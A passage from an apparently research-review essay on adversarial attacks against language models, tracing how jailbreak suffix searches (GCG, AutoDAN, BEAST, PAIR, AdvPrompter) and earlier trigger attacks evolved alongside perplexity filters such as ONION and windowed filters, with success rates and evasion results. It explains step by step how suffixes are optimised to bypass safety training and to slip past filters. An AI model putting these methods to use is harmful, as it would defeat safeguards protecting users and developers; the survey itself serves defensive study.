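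The inference results probably overstate the attack's success. One NUTS trigger, "the man drowned in hospital and died in", adds a claim to the sentence the classifier must judge. A sentence that was neither supported nor contradicted may really be contradicted once it mentions a drowned man, yet the test would count the classifier's new label as an error. A gibberish trigger is less likely to change the correct answer.

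### Adding a language-model penalty

The other early approach kept a free choice of words but added a fluency penalty to the objective, as He and Glass had done. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, combined the penalty with a relaxed search, which works on blends of tokens instead of single ones. Their method, GBDA, keeps a score for every vocabulary token at every position and turns the scores into probabilities. It adds random noise to the scores, blends the token embeddings accordingly, and uses gradients to reduce

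classification loss + λ₁ × (negative log-likelihood of the text) + λ₂ × (1 − similarity to the original)

He and Glass's relaxed search had failed when they rounded its word blends to real words. GBDA instead draws up to 100 real token sequences from the final probabilities and stops when one fools the classifier. Its task is also easier because it starts from a genuine text and only has to change the label the classifier assigns.

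GBDA cut the accuracy of a news classifier based on the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%. Guo and colleagues give no success rate without the fluency penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty made the attack less successful. They illustrate its effect with examples instead. In a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the search without the penalty produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the penalty, the text was more fluent and used real words, but the talks were now with Barcelona, which changed the meaning.

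Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, measured success with and without a constraint. (This is a different Song from the one behind NUTS.) They attacked models that score how closely two texts are related, looking for an unrelated text that would get a high score. An attacker could, for example, insert such a text into an irrelevant article to raise the article in search results. To rule out genuine matches, they banned the main words of the original text and the 500 to 2,000 vocabulary words closest to it according to the model.

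Of the four searches compared, a simple HotFlip-style search and a stronger relaxed search, called aggressive, had no fluency constraint. The regularised search added a language-model penalty to the aggressive one. The natural search used a language model to generate text from left to right, with gradients shifting each word choice towards a higher score. All the rates below are percentages and concern classifiers or rankers.

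| Test of success | HotFlip-style | Aggressive | Regularised | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as paraphrase, Microsoft data | 67.3 | 97.8 | 81.0 | 98.6 |
| Accepted as paraphrase, Quora data | 54.8 | 97.3 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Irrelevant article enters top 10 | 0.0 | 49.9 | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Ranked first of 20 chat replies | 78.5 | 99.8 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| Ranked first as summary sentence | 67.9 | 99.4 | 90.7 | 30.4 |

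For chat replies, the table gives results for one of the two models Song, Rush and Shmatikov tested, and the other model's results were similar. Requiring natural text reduced the number of successful attacks by amounts that ranged from zero on the Microsoft data to about three-quarters in article search. They suggest that search queries are hard to match because the queries are short and narrow.

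The search method also mattered a great deal. On every test except summarisation, the natural search beat the unconstrained HotFlip-style search. Comparing only those two would have made fluency appear to help.

They also tested whether a filter based on GPT-2 perplexity could remove the attacks. A threshold that caught 90% of the aggressive attacks would have blocked at most 5.2% of genuine texts. A threshold that caught 90% of the natural attacks would have blocked 94.9% of genuine texts in the Microsoft data and 93.8% in the chat data, but only 13.7% in the news articles.

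The regularised texts often evaded the perplexity filter because they were predictable, even though they were unreadable. Language models give low perplexity to repeated common words, so Song, Rush and Shmatikov filled part of each text with runs such as "to to to to". They describe the results as even less fluent, but a filter that caught 90% of them would also have rejected between 16% and 77% of genuine texts. On the news articles, these texts were harder to filter out than the natural ones.

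### Letting the chatbot write the attack

Attacks on classifiers and rankers don't show whether readable triggers can control what a model writes. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) tested this on DialoGPT, a chatbot model. They generated 100 conversations between two copies of the model, with one attacking the other on the third turn. An attack succeeded if the next reply was toxic, whatever its wording.

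The baseline attack was a six-token universal trigger. A second attack, UAT-LM, added the trigger's log-probability under a language model to the search objective. The third, UTSC, used the trigger search only to collect single tokens. The attacking chatbot then wrote a message from each token and the conversation so far, and toxicity classifiers scored the messages. In the most successful version, UTSC-1, the attacker sent the message rated most toxic.

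| Message | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Universal trigger | about 10,000,000 |
| UAT-LM | about 10,000 |
| UTSC-1 | about 160 |
| No attack | about 39 |

The penalty reduced perplexity by a factor of a thousand but still left it far above that of ordinary conversation. Human raters gave UTSC-1 the highest average fluency score, with mostly moderate to good ratings, and rated the universal trigger very poorly.

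The same raters judged that each of the three attacks drew toxic replies in about 20% of conversations. Two of the automatic classifiers found more toxic replies with UAT-LM and UTSC-1, and the third found more with the universal trigger. With 100 conversations per attack, the margin of error on a difference between two rates near 20% is about 11 percentage points. The results therefore show that fluency did not greatly reduce attack success here, but the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

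UTSC-1 also had an advantage over the universal trigger because it could fit its message to the conversation and choose among several candidates. UAT-LM could do neither, but it still beat the universal trigger on two classifiers. A fluency penalty can't improve the best possible trigger, so the unconstrained search had probably missed better triggers. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the penalty led to more toxic triggers, which provoked more toxic replies.

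The version of UTSC that sent the least toxic candidate had the lowest attack success. Much of the readable attack's success therefore seems to have come from sending toxic messages to a chatbot that tended to give toxic replies to them. A toxicity filter on the input could block such messages even if a perplexity filter let them through.

### ONION and word-by-word filtering

While some researchers were trying to make triggers readable, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) built ONION, a defence that looks for words that don't fit. They designed it against backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a secret trigger appears. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) gives the tokens "cf" and "bb" as examples. Universal triggers work on models that nobody has tampered with, but a filter that checks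 only the input can treat them the same way as backdoor triggers.

ONION deletes each word in turn and measures the perplexity of what remains under GPT-2. *MSDT* (2022), which proposes an alternative defence, gives the suspicion score of word i as

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. If a sentence has a perplexity of 300 with "cf" and 60 without it, "cf" scores 240. An ordinary word, whose deletion might raise the perplexity to 310, scores −10. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the model. The whole-prompt perplexity filters of 2023 reject an input outright, whereas ONION tries to repair it.

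Perplexity is an average, so the same odd word raises it much less in a long text than in a short one. Deleting one word at a time also works less well against a phrase, because removing one of several adjacent odd words leaves the others in place, and removing a word from a fluent phrase may make the text less natural.

Later backdoors exploited this weakness. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* reports that ONION works against inserted words but not against triggers that are particular sentence structures. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) found that ONION missed most of the triggers in an attack on models that generate text, because the poisoned sentences kept their grammatical structure. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), attack success rates on a news-classification task ranged from about 26% to 100% after ONION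 was applied, depending on the backdoor and the model.

### More natural triggers against a filter

Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, tested a filter modelled on ONION against universal triggers optimized with and without a fluency term. Their targets were again classifiers, built on the language model RoBERTa. The fluency term rewards tokens that are probable after the preceding trigger tokens. LinkPrompt adds it to the classification attack objective, and the baseline, AToP, omits it.

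The resulting triggers, such as "Related Articles Sega Console Controller", look more like fragments of web pages than sentences. ChatGPT judged texts with LinkPrompt triggers more natural than texts with AToP triggers in 52% to 93% of comparisons, but Xu and Wang acknowledge that people still thought the triggers lacked naturalness.

In the next table, a trigger succeeds if it changes the label of a text that the classifier had labelled correctly. All figures are percentages. The LinkPrompt figures are averages over a more successful and a less successful group of triggers.

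| Task and trigger length | AToP before | AToP after | LinkPrompt before | LinkPrompt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3 tokens | 52.2 | 27.8 | 41.2 | 28.7 |
| Film reviews, 5 tokens | 62.6 | 41.6 | 75.4 | 54.8 |
| Film reviews, 7 tokens | 87.9 | 39.2 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| Hate speech, 3 tokens | 79.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 | 39.6 |
| Hate speech, 5 tokens | 57.2 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| Hate speech, 7 tokens | 74.7 | 43.0 | 59.8 | 50.0 |

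AToP did better in five of the six comparisons without the filter, but LinkPrompt did better in five with it, once by only a point. An attacker who expected this filter would therefore usually have preferred LinkPrompt's more natural trigger.

The filter also lowered accuracy on texts without any trigger, by 9.8 percentage points for film reviews and 15.9 for hate speech, presumably because it deleted words that the classifier needed. When such a deletion changes the label of an attacked text, it counts as a successful attack. This may explain why filtering raised the success rate of some of the weaker LinkPrompt triggers by up to 17 points. The most successful LinkPrompt triggers lost between 16 and 54 points, so adding a fluency term did not reliably protect triggers from the filter.

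## 2023: Optimised suffixes and the perplexity filter

In 2023, researchers returned to the harder task of making a language model write a chosen text. The models were now far larger, and developers had trained many of them to refuse harmful requests. By the end of the summer, one group had bypassed that training with mostly unreadable suffixes, and two other groups had proposed using perplexity to block them.

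### ARCA

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) presented ARCA, a search method for finding a model's failures before its release, in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They tested it on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, neither of which had been trained to refuse requests.

An auditor may know what kind of failure to look for but not its exact words. ARCA can therefore change both the prompt x and the output o, and it looks for the pair that maximises

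φ(x, o) + λ ln P(o | x)

The first term scores how well the pair fits the failure, for example an inoffensive prompt with an abusive completion. The second favours outputs that the model is likely to write. If P(o | x) is above 0.5, greedy decoding is certain to produce o, because every token in o has a probability above 0.5 and no alternative can be more likely. Jones and colleagues found that greedy decoding often produced o at much lower probabilities too.

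ARCA changes one token at a time, much as gibbs-enum does, but it ranks the candidates by averaging the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one.

When the output is fixed in advance, the test is the same as He and Glass's greedy hit. Jones and colleagues took abusive phrases of one to three tokens from online comments as target outputs and searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would produce them. They banned prompts that shared a token with the output, so the model could not copy it. On three-token phrases, every search method failed more often than it succeeded. Since some phrases may have no trigger, Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates using only the phrases that at least one run had produced. By this measure, ARCA's average success rate on GPT-2 was 58%, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient search,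 and 4% for GBDA.

The prompts were often gibberish. To make them more natural, Jones and colleagues added a perplexity term to the objective and sometimes fixed the opening words, such as "She said". They illustrate the results with examples instead of success rates, so it is unknown how much the perplexity term reduced attack success.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues gives an indirect idea of how much a fluency constraint reduces attack success. The targets were the names of the 100 US senators, and many of the nonsensical prompts were lists of capitalised words, so they repeated the search with lowercase tokens only. ARCA's success rate fell from 72% to 55% on GPT-2 and from 58% to 41% on GPT-J. AutoPrompt's fell from 58% to 30% and from 50% to 26%. AutoPrompt, the weaker search, therefore lost nearly half of its successes, while ARCA lost only 24% to 29%. Lowercase text is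 not necessarily fluent, but a fluency constraint could well have a similar effect, in which case tests with a weak search would exaggerate how much it reduces attack success.

The prompts for GPT-J were also more natural than those for GPT-2, although the objective in this comparison did not favour fluency. Measured with a larger model, their average log-perplexity was 0.6 to 5 lower, depending on prompt length, which is a factor of about 2 to 150 in perplexity. Jones and colleagues took this as a sign that better models have more natural triggers, though they compared only two models.

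### How GCG finds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their attack adds a 20-token suffix to an unchanged harmful request. The target output is only the opening of a reply, "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that begins this way usually goes on to comply.

A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, because many different answers would serve the attacker equally well and the model may be more likely to produce one of the others. "Sure" alone would be too loose, because a suffix with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. Restating the request in the target keeps the model on the subject.

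The loss is the negative log-probability of this opening, and the search reduces it as follows:

1. Start from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. At every position in the suffix, use the gradient to list the 256 replacement tokens that look most promising.
3. Pick 512 single-token replacements at random from these lists.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 and keep the one with the lowest loss.
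5. Repeat 500 times.

The lists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 replacements, so each step tests a tenth of them. AutoPrompt works almost the same way but chooses one position beforehand and tests replacements only there. This difference had a large effect. With the same number of model runs, GCG made the chatbot Vicuna-7B output 88% of a set of harmful strings exactly, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2, the figures were 57% and 3%.

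GCG finds a suffix that works for many requests by summing the losses and gradients over them. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works for all the earlier ones. It can also sum over several models, provided they divide text into the same tokens.

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. Suffixes optimised for a single request succeeded on only 56% with Llama-2. GCG's search for a single request could also have found the universal suffix, so it probably missed suffixes that would have worked.

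### From gibbs-enum to GCG

GCG ranks and tests replacements much like Gibbs-enum, He and Glass's 2018 search. For a given target, the two losses differ only by a constant factor. Gibbs-enum settles the positions one by one in order, while GCG compares candidates across the whole suffix and makes one replacement at a time. GCG also has no fluency penalty.

A larger number of model runs does not explain GCG's success. GCG runs the model 512 × 500 = 256,000 times per suffix, while gibbs-enum could run its chatbot up to 750,000 times per target (15 positions, 100 words, 50 sweeps and ten restarts). Each run took far more compute in 2023, however, because the models were much larger.

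The harmful strings allow a rough comparison with He and Glass's 2018 results. Zou and colleagues let the search write the entire prompt and required the model to output the string exactly, as in a greedy hit. The strings averaged 16 tokens, longer than most of He and Glass's targets. In 2018, the unconstrained search had rarely produced a malicious target exactly. An attacker could now use gibberish to control a chatbot's output precisely, at least if the chatbot's weights were public, possibly because developers had trained the newer models to follow instructions, and an instruction can specify the reply.

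Zou and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked such attacks because they worked on classifiers. A film review turned into gibberish has no correct label, so misclassifying it proves little, but a harmful request followed by gibberish is still harmful, and a model that answers it has clearly failed.

Some of the suffixes were partly readable. One contained a legible instruction to repeat the first sentence and begin with "Sure", although the search started from an arbitrary string and did not reward readability. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such fragments were more common when they optimised over several requests and models.

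### Transfer to commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, then tried the suffixes on commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests. The next table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Chatbot | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
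| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

In the last column, the attacker has up to four attempts at each request, and the PaLM-2 figures count a success if any of eight sampled replies complied. The high rates for GPT-3.5 may be partly due to Vicuna's training data, which came from conversations with ChatGPT. Success against other models rose in the first half of the optimisation and then fell, even as the loss on the models used for the optimisation kept improving.

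### A filter based on GPT-2

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) proposed a filter about a month after GCG appeared. Unlike ONION, the filter scores the prompt as a whole. It uses GPT-2 as the reference model, so it does not need access to the chatbot it protects.

They generated 1,407 prompts with Zou and colleagues' code, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Most of the rest appear to have been the unoptimised prompts that the search starts from, which did not work as attacks in their tests. The filter therefore probably caught a larger share of the working attacks than of all the prompts.

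The harder problem was false positives, ordinary prompts that the filter would block. Alon and Kamfonas gathered about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including questions about passages, programming tasks and conversations with GPT-4. Many of the high-perplexity prompts were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GPT-2 could not compute a perplexity for one-token messages such as "continue" and "thanks", which make sense only as part of a conversation.

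A one-letter typo can push a short prompt past a perplexity threshold of 1,000. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137, and misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. High perplexity is common in a four-word message but rare in a prompt as long as a request with a GCG suffix, so length helps to separate the two. They compared the classifier with a plain threshold by the F2 score,

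F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags. F2 gives more weight to recall, which suits a defender who would rather block a few ordinary prompts than miss an attack. The classifier's F2 score was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a threshold of 1,000. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data, so the filter would score lower on a service that receives few attacks.

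The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. These prompts, designed to get around a model's training, read like ordinary text.

### Thresholds and ten-token windows

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a similar filter within weeks of Alon and Kamfonas. They measured each prompt's perplexity with the chatbot receiving it, instead of a separate reference model. They used the harmful requests in AdvBench, a collection by Zou and colleagues, and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request without a suffix. The filter therefore blocks an AdvBench request only if an added suffix raises its perplexity above that threshold.

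A long prompt dilutes a suffix just as it dilutes a single odd word. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes a case in which the suffix had about 25 tokens and the template around it about 500. Suppose that ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and the suffix one of 5,000. With a request of 25 tokens, half of the prompt is suffix, and the perplexity of the whole is

exp((25 ln 20 + 25 ln 5,000) / 50) ≈ 316

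With the 500-token template in place of the request, it is

exp((500 ln 20 + 25 ln 5,000) / 525) ≈ 26

The suffix raises the perplexity of the longer prompt only from 20 to 26, too little for any usable threshold to detect.

Jain and colleagues' second filter avoids this by dividing the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flagging the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench. In the example, a window that falls entirely inside the suffix has a perplexity of 5,000 however long the prompt is. A suffix of five tokens can fill at most half a window, which lowers the window's perplexity to about 316. The best window length therefore depends on the suffix, and ten tokens worked best on average across the suffix lengths they tried.

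*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the ten-token window, sliding it across model responses to look for signs of attack. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a detector that flags individual tokens based on their improbability and context.

### Optimising against the filter

Both of Jain and colleagues' filters stopped almost all ordinary GCG attacks. Without a filter, the attack suffixes, which were optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded on 79% of requests with Vicuna and 96% with Guanaco. The plain filter let through 1% of attacks on one of the five chatbots tested and none on the other four. The windowed filter let through none on any chatbot.

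These attacks had not been designed to avoid a filter. For an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, Jain and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG's loss:

(1 − α) × target loss + α × perplexity loss

With α at 0.1, almost all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The attack's success rate fell to about that of requests with no suffix, and heavier penalties reduced it further. Without a suffix, the chatbots Vicuna and Guanaco complied with 5% and 31% of the harmful requests, respectively.

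Jain and colleagues then shortened the suffix, keeping α at 0.1.

| Suffix length in tokens | Attack success rate | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 52% | 32% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% |

The ten-token suffixes were more successful and harder to detect than the 20-token ones. If 32% is roughly the rate without an attack, the ten-token suffixes added about 20 percentage points. The differences in how often the suffixes passed the filter are less certain. If each figure comes from 100 requests, as in Jain and colleagues' other tests of the penalty, the gap between 32% and 27% could easily be due to chance.

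An attacker needs a suffix that both passes the filter and works, but the table doesn't give the share that did both. For ten-token suffixes, that share could be anywhere from zero to 32%. If passing the filter and working were independent, it would be about 17%, and some of those requests would have succeeded without a suffix.

The test of success adds further uncertainty. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 phrases, most of them typical of refusals, so a full answer that included the word "illegal" would count as a failed attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes also produce false successes. If so, some of the drop in success under the fluency penalty may be a drop in false successes.

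Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, found much the same when they gave GCG perplexity penalties of various weights. Some suffixes were readable and others were successful, but none were clearly both. They blame the way GCG edits a suffix of fixed length, since replacing an early token can change the meaning of everything after it. The number of readable options also varies along a sentence. Many tokens can follow "by", but almost the only one that can follow "by inject" is "ing". A search that treats all positions alike will often spoil the text at positions where few tokens fit.

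### Blocking ordinary users

Jain and colleagues also ran the filters on ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions. On average, 93.7% passed the plain filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. The share blocked by the windowed filter depended on the chatbot doing the scoring, from about 2% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco.

AdvBench consists of short requests in plain English, so a threshold that lets all of them through can block more varied prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics. A defender can instead set the threshold on ordinary text and choose the false-positive rate directly. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* does this and limits the rate to 5%.

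Even a modest false-positive rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the windowed filter catches them all, it will also flag about 89 ordinary prompts for each attack. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting one ordinary request in ten would be unacceptable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence, such as a second model that rewords them. Rewording every prompt with ChatGPT reduced attack success on both Vicuna and Guanaco to about the level without a suffix. But it also made the chatbots' answers to ordinary instructions 10% to 15% worse, which is a reason to reword only the flagged prompts.

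### Strong filters or weak searches

Jain and colleagues offered two explanations for why GCG could not get past the filter without losing its effect, but left the question open. The filter may be a strong defence, stronger than similar defences are for images. Or the searches available in 2023 may have been too weak to find suffixes that were both fluent and successful.

The perplexity filter may be harder to beat than detectors of altered images, which attackers have repeatedly beaten by adding the detector to the search objective. An image has a very large number of pixels, and the attacker can adjust each one slightly, so a search can usually fool both the classifier and the detector. Searching for a suffix is harder because it has only 20 tokens, and each can be changed only by replacing it with a different token. Jain and colleagues expected this difficulty to help defenders in practice.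 They limited the attacker's computation instead of requiring inputs that look innocent, since they argued that nobody checks what users type into a chatbot. The limit was 513,000 model runs over two models, and they estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier.

Zhu and colleagues mention another reason the filter might be strong. It only has to recognise unusual text, which is easier than recognising attacks. Models trained on nearly all possible inputs of a simple kind, such as images of handwritten digits, have been hard to fool when used to detect unusual inputs, and language models have been trained on an enormous range of text.

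However, Jain and colleagues' own results suggest that the search was weak. GCG did worse with 20 tokens than with ten, even though a thorough search should be able to use the many extra options that 20 tokens provide. Jain and colleagues point out that more tokens also mean a larger space to search, which a partly random method on a fixed budget may cover badly.

The form of the penalty may also have reduced GCG's attack success. Jain and colleagues' penalty still applied after a suffix was fluent enough to pass the filter, so the search kept giving up attack success for unnecessary fluency, whereas He and Glass applied theirs only while the input was not plausible enough. He and Glass also kept most of their average hits with a λ of 1, nominally nine times the weight of an α of 0.1, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.11. However, the models and tests of success were too different for a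 direct comparison.

The human-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed are more direct evidence. They passed as ordinary text and, according to the collection they came from, worked on GPT-4. If so, fluent, successful inputs did exist for at least some safety-trained models, and GCG's failure to find them is explained more by its search method than by the models. These jailbreaks were often much longer than 20 tokens, though, so they do not prove that a short fluent suffix exists. Later adaptive attacks that used other search methods were also evidence that the earlier searches were weak.

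The filter could still help defenders as long as attackers relied on GCG. In the Gemini study, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto requirement for attacks because perplexity filters had become an established defence.

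## 2023–2024: Attacks written to read like ordinary text

The jailbreaks that got past Alon and Kamfonas's classifier were written by hand, which limited their number. From late 2023, researchers published automated attacks whose inputs were also fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. Some build the text one token at a time, choosing likely tokens, and others have a language model write it. A few keep the older method of searching over tokens with a penalty for improbable text, but improve the search.

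### Building a suffix from left to right

AutoDAN, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, adds a suffix to a harmful request and aims for a compliant opening, as GCG does. But it starts with an empty suffix and adds one token at a time. Each candidate token x gets the score

w × ln P(target | request, suffix so far, x) + ln P(x | request, suffix so far)

The first term favours tokens that make the target output more probable, and the second favours tokens that read naturally after the preceding text. The search never changes an earlier token, so it can't spoil a completed phrase, whereas GCG's edits often did.

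The score also adapts to how much choice each position offers. If the two most natural tokens have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05, their second terms differ by only ln(0.06/0.05) ≈ 0.18, so a slight advantage in reaching the target can decide between them. After "by inject", the token "ing" might have a probability of 0.98 and the next most likely token 0.0001. Their second terms then differ by ln(0.98/0.0001) ≈ 9.2, so the alternative needs a far larger advantage to score higher.

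Scoring the whole vocabulary this way would be slow, so AutoDAN first uses gradients to shortlist tokens. GCG chooses its shortlist using only the target, and Zhu and colleagues found that such a list often leaves out the readable tokens. A fluency penalty applied afterwards then has no suitable tokens to favor. AutoDAN chooses its shortlist using both the target and fluency. When Zhu and colleagues removed fluency from that step, the perplexity of the suffixes rose above 100.

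The attacks were tested with and without a filter that blocked prompts with a perplexity above 884, a threshold that would have blocked 10% of ordinary prompts. An attack counted as successful if the reply did not begin with a typical refusal phrase. On new requests to Vicuna, GCG succeeded 96% of the time without the filter and never with it. With an added fluency penalty, GCG succeeded 87% of the time without the filter and 21% with it. AutoDAN succeeded 88% of the time in both cases.

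AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna had an average perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary prompts. A filter strict enough to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60% would have blocked more than 90% of ordinary prompts. It probably helped AutoDAN that the filter measured perplexity with Vicuna-13B, a larger version of the model used to guide the search. Suffixes built with two other models, Guanaco and Pythia, scored 42 and 63 on the same filter, still far below its threshold.

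*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, which also works from left to right but ranks candidate texts only by how probable they make the target, without scoring fluency. It draws candidate tokens at random from the attacked model's own predictions, so very improbable tokens seldom come up. It keeps several partial suffixes at each step, so one poor early choice need not ruin the result. The attacker needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients.

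BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B, using one minute on a single graphics processor per request. Sadasivan and colleagues counted a success if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase. When they added a perplexity filter with the same kind of threshold that Jain and colleagues used, the rate fell to 70%, so choosing likely tokens did not guarantee that a suffix would pass. Considering more candidates per step raised success from 66% to 98%, but they note that it made the suffixes less readable.

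### Two attacks named AutoDAN

Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues published another attack called AutoDAN in 2023. It starts from human-written jailbreaks and improves them with a genetic algorithm, recombining and altering the texts and keeping the more successful ones. Much of its fluency therefore comes from the human originals, whereas Zhu's AutoDAN can write a prompt from scratch. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that genetic attacks like this one had high success rates on Llama-2, where their own method did poorly.

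Liu's and Zhu's attacks are both called AutoDAN, which makes later comparisons hard to read. Sadasivan and colleagues call Liu's attack AutoDAN-1 and Zhu's AutoDAN-2. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites Liu's paper for AutoDAN but describes the attack as a gradient-based search for suffixes, which fits Zhu's method better. From here on, AutoDAN means Zhu's attack unless the text mentions Liu.

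### Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Zhu and colleagues also built suffixes on Vicuna-7B and sent them to the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service. Azure screened prompts and replies for harmful content, and in some tests Zhu and colleagues placed their perplexity filter in front of it. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the chatbot complied, before Azure screened the reply.

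| Attack | GPT-3.5, no perplexity filter | GPT-3.5, with filter | GPT-4, no perplexity filter | GPT-4, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG with fluency penalty | 12.2 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 66.1 | 66.1 | 29.4 | 29.4 |

The perplexity filter stopped none of AutoDAN's prompts. Azure's own prompt filter, which looks for harmful content, stopped 21% of them, compared with 10% of GCG's when the perplexity filter was off. Readable text may have made the harmful request easier to recognise.

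AutoDAN beat GCG by a wide margin even without a perplexity filter, so the more fluent attack was also the more successful one in this test. Zhu and colleagues conclude that readable suffixes transfer better to new models and requests when the attacker has little to optimise on. In another test, AutoDAN suffixes optimised for a single request worked on 78% of other requests to Vicuna, compared with 44% for GCG suffixes. Perhaps unreadable suffixes depend more on quirks of the model and request used to find them, while readable ones have a meaning that other models also respond to.

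GCG was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its suffixes were optimised on only one model. The original GCG work had optimised suffixes on several models at once, and one of those suffixes did about as well on GPT-4 as AutoDAN did here, although the versions and requests differed. The test is therefore good evidence that AutoDAN transfers better from a single model, but not that gibberish transfers badly in general.

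Counting successes with a list of refusal phrases also inflated the rates. Two of the researchers read 600 other replies to AutoDAN prompts and judged whether the chatbot had given harmful help. They put the success rate against GPT-4 at 10.5%, compared with 23.5% using the list. GPT-4 often went along with a request at first and then steered the answer towards something harmless. If each model's share of false successes was the same in the transfer test, AutoDAN's success rate would fall from 29.4% to about 13% against GPT-4 and from 66.1% to about 51% against GPT-3.5. The researchers did not check replies to GCG this way, so it is unclear whether the error favoured either attack. These results apply only to chatbots as they were in 2023.

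### Letting a language model write the attack

Language models write fluent text by default, so an attacker can also use one to write the prompts. In PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model writes a prompt, the target chatbot replies, and another model rates the reply. The first model then uses this feedback to try to improve the prompt. The goal is a high rating rather than a particular output, and the rating does not measure fluency. The attacker only needs to send the chatbot prompts and read its replies.

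According to Zhu and colleagues, PAIR needs far fewer model runs than AutoDAN, but it relies on detailed hand-written instructions that contain known jailbreak strategies. Part of its success therefore comes from human ingenuity. PAIR can also rewrite the whole request, so the chatbot may answer a milder question than the original. For this reason, Beetham and colleagues left PAIR out of their main comparison.

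AdvPrompter, which appeared in 2024, keeps the request unchanged and trains a language model to write a suffix for it. Beetham and colleagues give its objective as

minimise over θ: Σ J(x, q_θ(x), y)

Here x is a harmful request, y is the target reply, and q_θ(x) is the suffix produced by the writing model with weights θ. J is the negative log-probability of the target given the request and suffix. Training alternates between searching for a good suffix for each request and updating θ so that the model writes such suffixes. The attacker can then use the model to write suffixes for new requests without another search.

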